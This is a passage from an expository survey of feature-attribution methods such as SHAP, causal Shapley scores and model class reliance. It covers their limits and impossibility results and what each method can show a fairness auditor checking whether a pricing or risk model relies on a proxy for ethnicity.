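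Janzing and colleagues argue that the original SHAP software was right to ignore the dependence between features, although it did so as a shortcut. Their causal argument separates a person's real features from the values entered into the model. The entered values cause the output, no matter how the real features affect one another. To find the effect of one entry, we set it to a value and draw the other entries from their usual joint distribution, without adjusting them to match. This requires no causal knowledge of the real world.

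In the insurance example, the method changes the postcode on the application form while the applicant stays in the same house. Ethnicity isn't on the form, so it scores zero, as it does with gradients.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests both versions and finds a use for each. In the first experiment, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers on a lending site would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking used scores from setting values than when it used scores from observing them. But this result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's score from setting values is w_j(x_j − mean of x_j), which is how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its mean.

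The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes. Observing values recovered more of the 40 genes, because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop others that matter. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, worked about as well and took seconds instead of hours. An auditor can't replace the model this way, because they have to assess the one a company actually uses.

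A third example is closer to proxy detection. The researchers predicted the five-year mortality of 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index scored zero when they set feature values but received credit when they observed them. The researchers suggest using this difference to detect reliance on an excluded sensitive feature, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could also do so. Mase and colleagues also want fairness audits to score unused variables, but they note that telling a loan applicant to change such a variable would be bad advice.

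Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between setting feature values and observing them a "catch-22". Setting them requires predictions for unrealistic cases. Observing them requires a model of how the features occur together, with up to 2^d distributions for d features, and the results depend on which variables the analyst counts as features.

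The last problem is that duplicating a feature can change the importance assigned to the others, as when ethnicity's Shapley effect fell because the insurer stored the postcode twice. Kumar and colleagues point out that if an ordinary feature always matches a protected attribute, two fairness audits of the same model can disagree just because one counts both features and the other counts only one.

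They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Their objection is a strong reason not to use a Shapley score as the only result of an audit, but it doesn't affect the first-order index of a protected attribute.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that observing values also causes trouble when data are sparse. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, f = X₁, and no two people share a value of either feature. If the analyst estimates averages by exact matching, matching on X₂ leaves only the person in question, so X₂ appears to determine the output and gets half the credit. Sorting people into bands of similar values, as cohort Shapley does, reduces this error. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over the two versions as ongoing.

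### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some problems with attribution remain even if the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standardised and Gaussian. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2. The feature's score is therefore 2, but this does not mean that raising x further would help, since any change would lower the output.

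Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some reference data.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

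Integrated gradients and the version of SHAP that sets values have both properties. The version that observes values doesn't have linearity, because it can credit an input that contributes nothing to the sum.

The theorem also assumes that some reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including piecewise linear ones. If a model depends on only one input, the two properties fix that input's score at f(x) minus the average of f. We can therefore choose any behaviour near x, then raise or lower the function elsewhere until the average gives any score we like. A model that rises near x can have the same score as one that falls there. In the worst case, someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess which model they have.

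Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether these failures occur in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the scores whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They considered changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

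One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case over a very flexible class of models. For a linear model, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a very simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is random. Under mild conditions on the data, the score and the slope at x = 1 have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

A better reply is that SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, so analysts shouldn't expect it to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues partly agree, since they advise analysts to define the task first and then query the model directly. They also prove that the gradient is reliable for very small changes.

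*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reaches a related result for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. It defines a feature as irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that explains the prediction, and proves that irrelevant features can get higher Shapley scores than relevant ones. Both results are about what a model does with its inputs, so neither is an argument against measuring how much information the model's output carries about ethnicity.

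### Why causal direction matters

An auditor who knows the model and the joint distribution exactly may still be unable to tell how the attribute and the proxy came to be correlated. In the postcode example, ethnicity D might shape the postcode summary X, as in the earlier case of landlords who turn away members of one group, or something in a family's history might affect both. If D and X each have a correlation of 0.949 with this common cause and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.949² = 0.9. With Gaussian variables, the joint distribution of D and X is the same in both cases, so every index based on it is the same.

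Two modified Shapley scores can separate the cases, provided that the auditor already knows which one applies. *Asymmetric* scores, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, use only orders that reveal causes before their effects. *Causal* scores, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), calculate what would happen if we set a real feature to a value and let its effects follow. For a person with D = 1, the scores of D are:

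| Score of D | D shapes X | D and X have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley, observing values | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.45 | 0 |

If D influences X, setting D to 1 raises the average X to 0.9, and averaging over the two orders gives D a score of 0.45. If D and X are related only through a common cause, setting D leaves X unchanged, so D scores zero.

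People may also judge the fairness of the two cases differently. In the first case, the insurer's prices pass on the landlords' discrimination. In the second, ethnicity didn't affect where anyone lives, so some people would object less to the price difference. Others would object just as much, because the ethnic groups pay different prices either way.

Popoola and Sheppard argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that no one can ever determine from observational data alone whether a model's reasoning treats groups fairly. They are right about questions such as what price a person would have been offered if their ethnicity had been different, since the answer depends on how ethnicity affects the rest of their life. But an auditor can still learn how a model responds to its inputs by changing them and running the model.

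### The range of importance across good models

When many models predict almost equally well, an auditor can report the range of their importance scores instead of one model's score. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, first define a single model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

model reliance = error after shuffling the feature / ordinary error

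A model's reliance on a feature is its expected error after that feature is shuffled, divided by its original expected error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in a chosen class, such as linear models, whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model.

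For the near-duplicate models X₁ + k(X₁ − X₂), with an outcome of X₁ plus noise and ε = 0.02, the range covers every k from −1 to 1:

| Feature shuffled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| X₂ | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Both together | 2.9 | 3.0 |

A good model might therefore ignore X₁ or depend on it heavily, but every good model in this class depends on the pair to about the same degree.

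Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS. They couldn't run the tool, so they fitted flexible models that predicted its scores from the Broward County records. The range of reliance they found applies to COMPAS only if at least one accurate model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. On that assumption, they concluded that race, sex and possible proxies missing from the data are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

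This is a modest conclusion, because a factor can matter without being dominant. Shuffling race and sex also leaves age and prior arrests unchanged, so it doesn't count any racial information those columns carry. The result is therefore compatible with Mase and colleagues' finding that knowing a defendant's race changes the expected prediction on average.

The method is also hard to apply to complex models. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel-based models, but calculating the range for neural networks was an open problem when they wrote.

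### What would settle the question

The simplest remedy is to group correlated features and score the group, as in the last row of the table above. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas group scores can succeed. The auditor learns how much the group matters but not which of its features the model uses. This is often enough. For example, an auditor who finds that two postcode summaries jointly determine the price doesn't need to know how the model divides its weight between them.

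The auditor can also gather cases in which the features disagree. This is easier when studying a fixed model than outcomes, because a fixed model's predictions usually have no noise. One person with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1.1 is enough to distinguish f = X₁ from f = X₂. A more flexible model may behave differently elsewhere, so the auditor needs such cases across the whole range of the data.

Outcomes are noisy, so it helps to choose the cases carefully. If standardized features X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the auditor collects outcomes only for the roughly 5% of people whose values differ by more than twice that, each person provides, on average, as much information about how the outcome depends on X₁ rather than X₂ as 5.7 people chosen at random. Choosing people by their features doesn't bias a correctly specified regression.

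If the features never disagree in the data, the auditor can query the model at combinations that don't occur there. Yadav and colleagues call a property *testable* if any two models that agree on every available input must also agree on the property. When X₁ and X₂ always match, functional reliance isn't testable from recorded data alone, but it becomes testable once the auditor can submit any input. A company can reduce the number of queries needed by also returning, for each input, the closest input that would get a different decision. For a linear classifier, the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the weights, so one truthful answer shows which features the model uses.

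Without such help, an auditor may need many queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to have a 90% chance of correctly determining whether a model's output changes by more than 1% when ten pixels each change by up to 5%. This assumes that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Which column the model uses may also matter little in practice. If X₁ and X₂ match for every customer, the choice doesn't affect anyone's price. It would matter if the columns later differed, for instance because one data supplier updated its records before the other.

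To establish proxy use, the auditor needs outcomes by group. Queries can't establish it, as the two insurance prices with identical indices showed. Suppose the auditor in the postcode example regresses claims on X and D. The coefficient of D is 0 if claims follow road danger and 1.11 if they follow ethnicity. With 100 customers and a noise variance of 1, its standard error is 0.23, so the auditor could easily tell the two cases apart. Real claims are much noisier, because most policyholders don't claim in a given year. If the noise variance were 100 times as large, the auditor would need 10,000 customers for the same precision.

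A stronger proxy requires even more customers, and if X and D matched perfectly, no number would be enough. The auditor would then need a population in which X and D differ, or other evidence about what causes the claims.

The auditor can investigate causal direction by recording the suspected common cause, family history. If it accounts for the whole correlation, D should no longer predict X among people with the same family history. If D still predicts X, the landlords' discrimination could explain this, but so could another, unrecorded common cause.

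Developers can also design a model so that its attributions understate the role of a feature. The choice of measure therefore depends on the question, the access the auditor has and what the measure can miss:

| Question | Suitable measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output respond to this input? | gradients or paired queries | what the input stands in for |
| How closely does the output follow the attribute? | first-order index, with group averages | why they are related, and effects that appear only in combination with other attributes |
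| What does this input add to the others? | total index or conditional importance | inputs with near-duplicates |
| How can correlated variables share the credit? | Shapley effects or disentangled importance | whether the model uses a variable, and changes caused by adding columns |
| How much might a model that nobody can query rely on a feature? | model class reliance | models unlike any in the chosen class |
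| Does a price rely on inferring the attribute? | proxy discrimination measure (PD), with outcomes by group | risk factors that nobody recorded |
| Does the attribute affect the output by shaping other features? | causal Shapley scores | errors in the assumed causal relationships |
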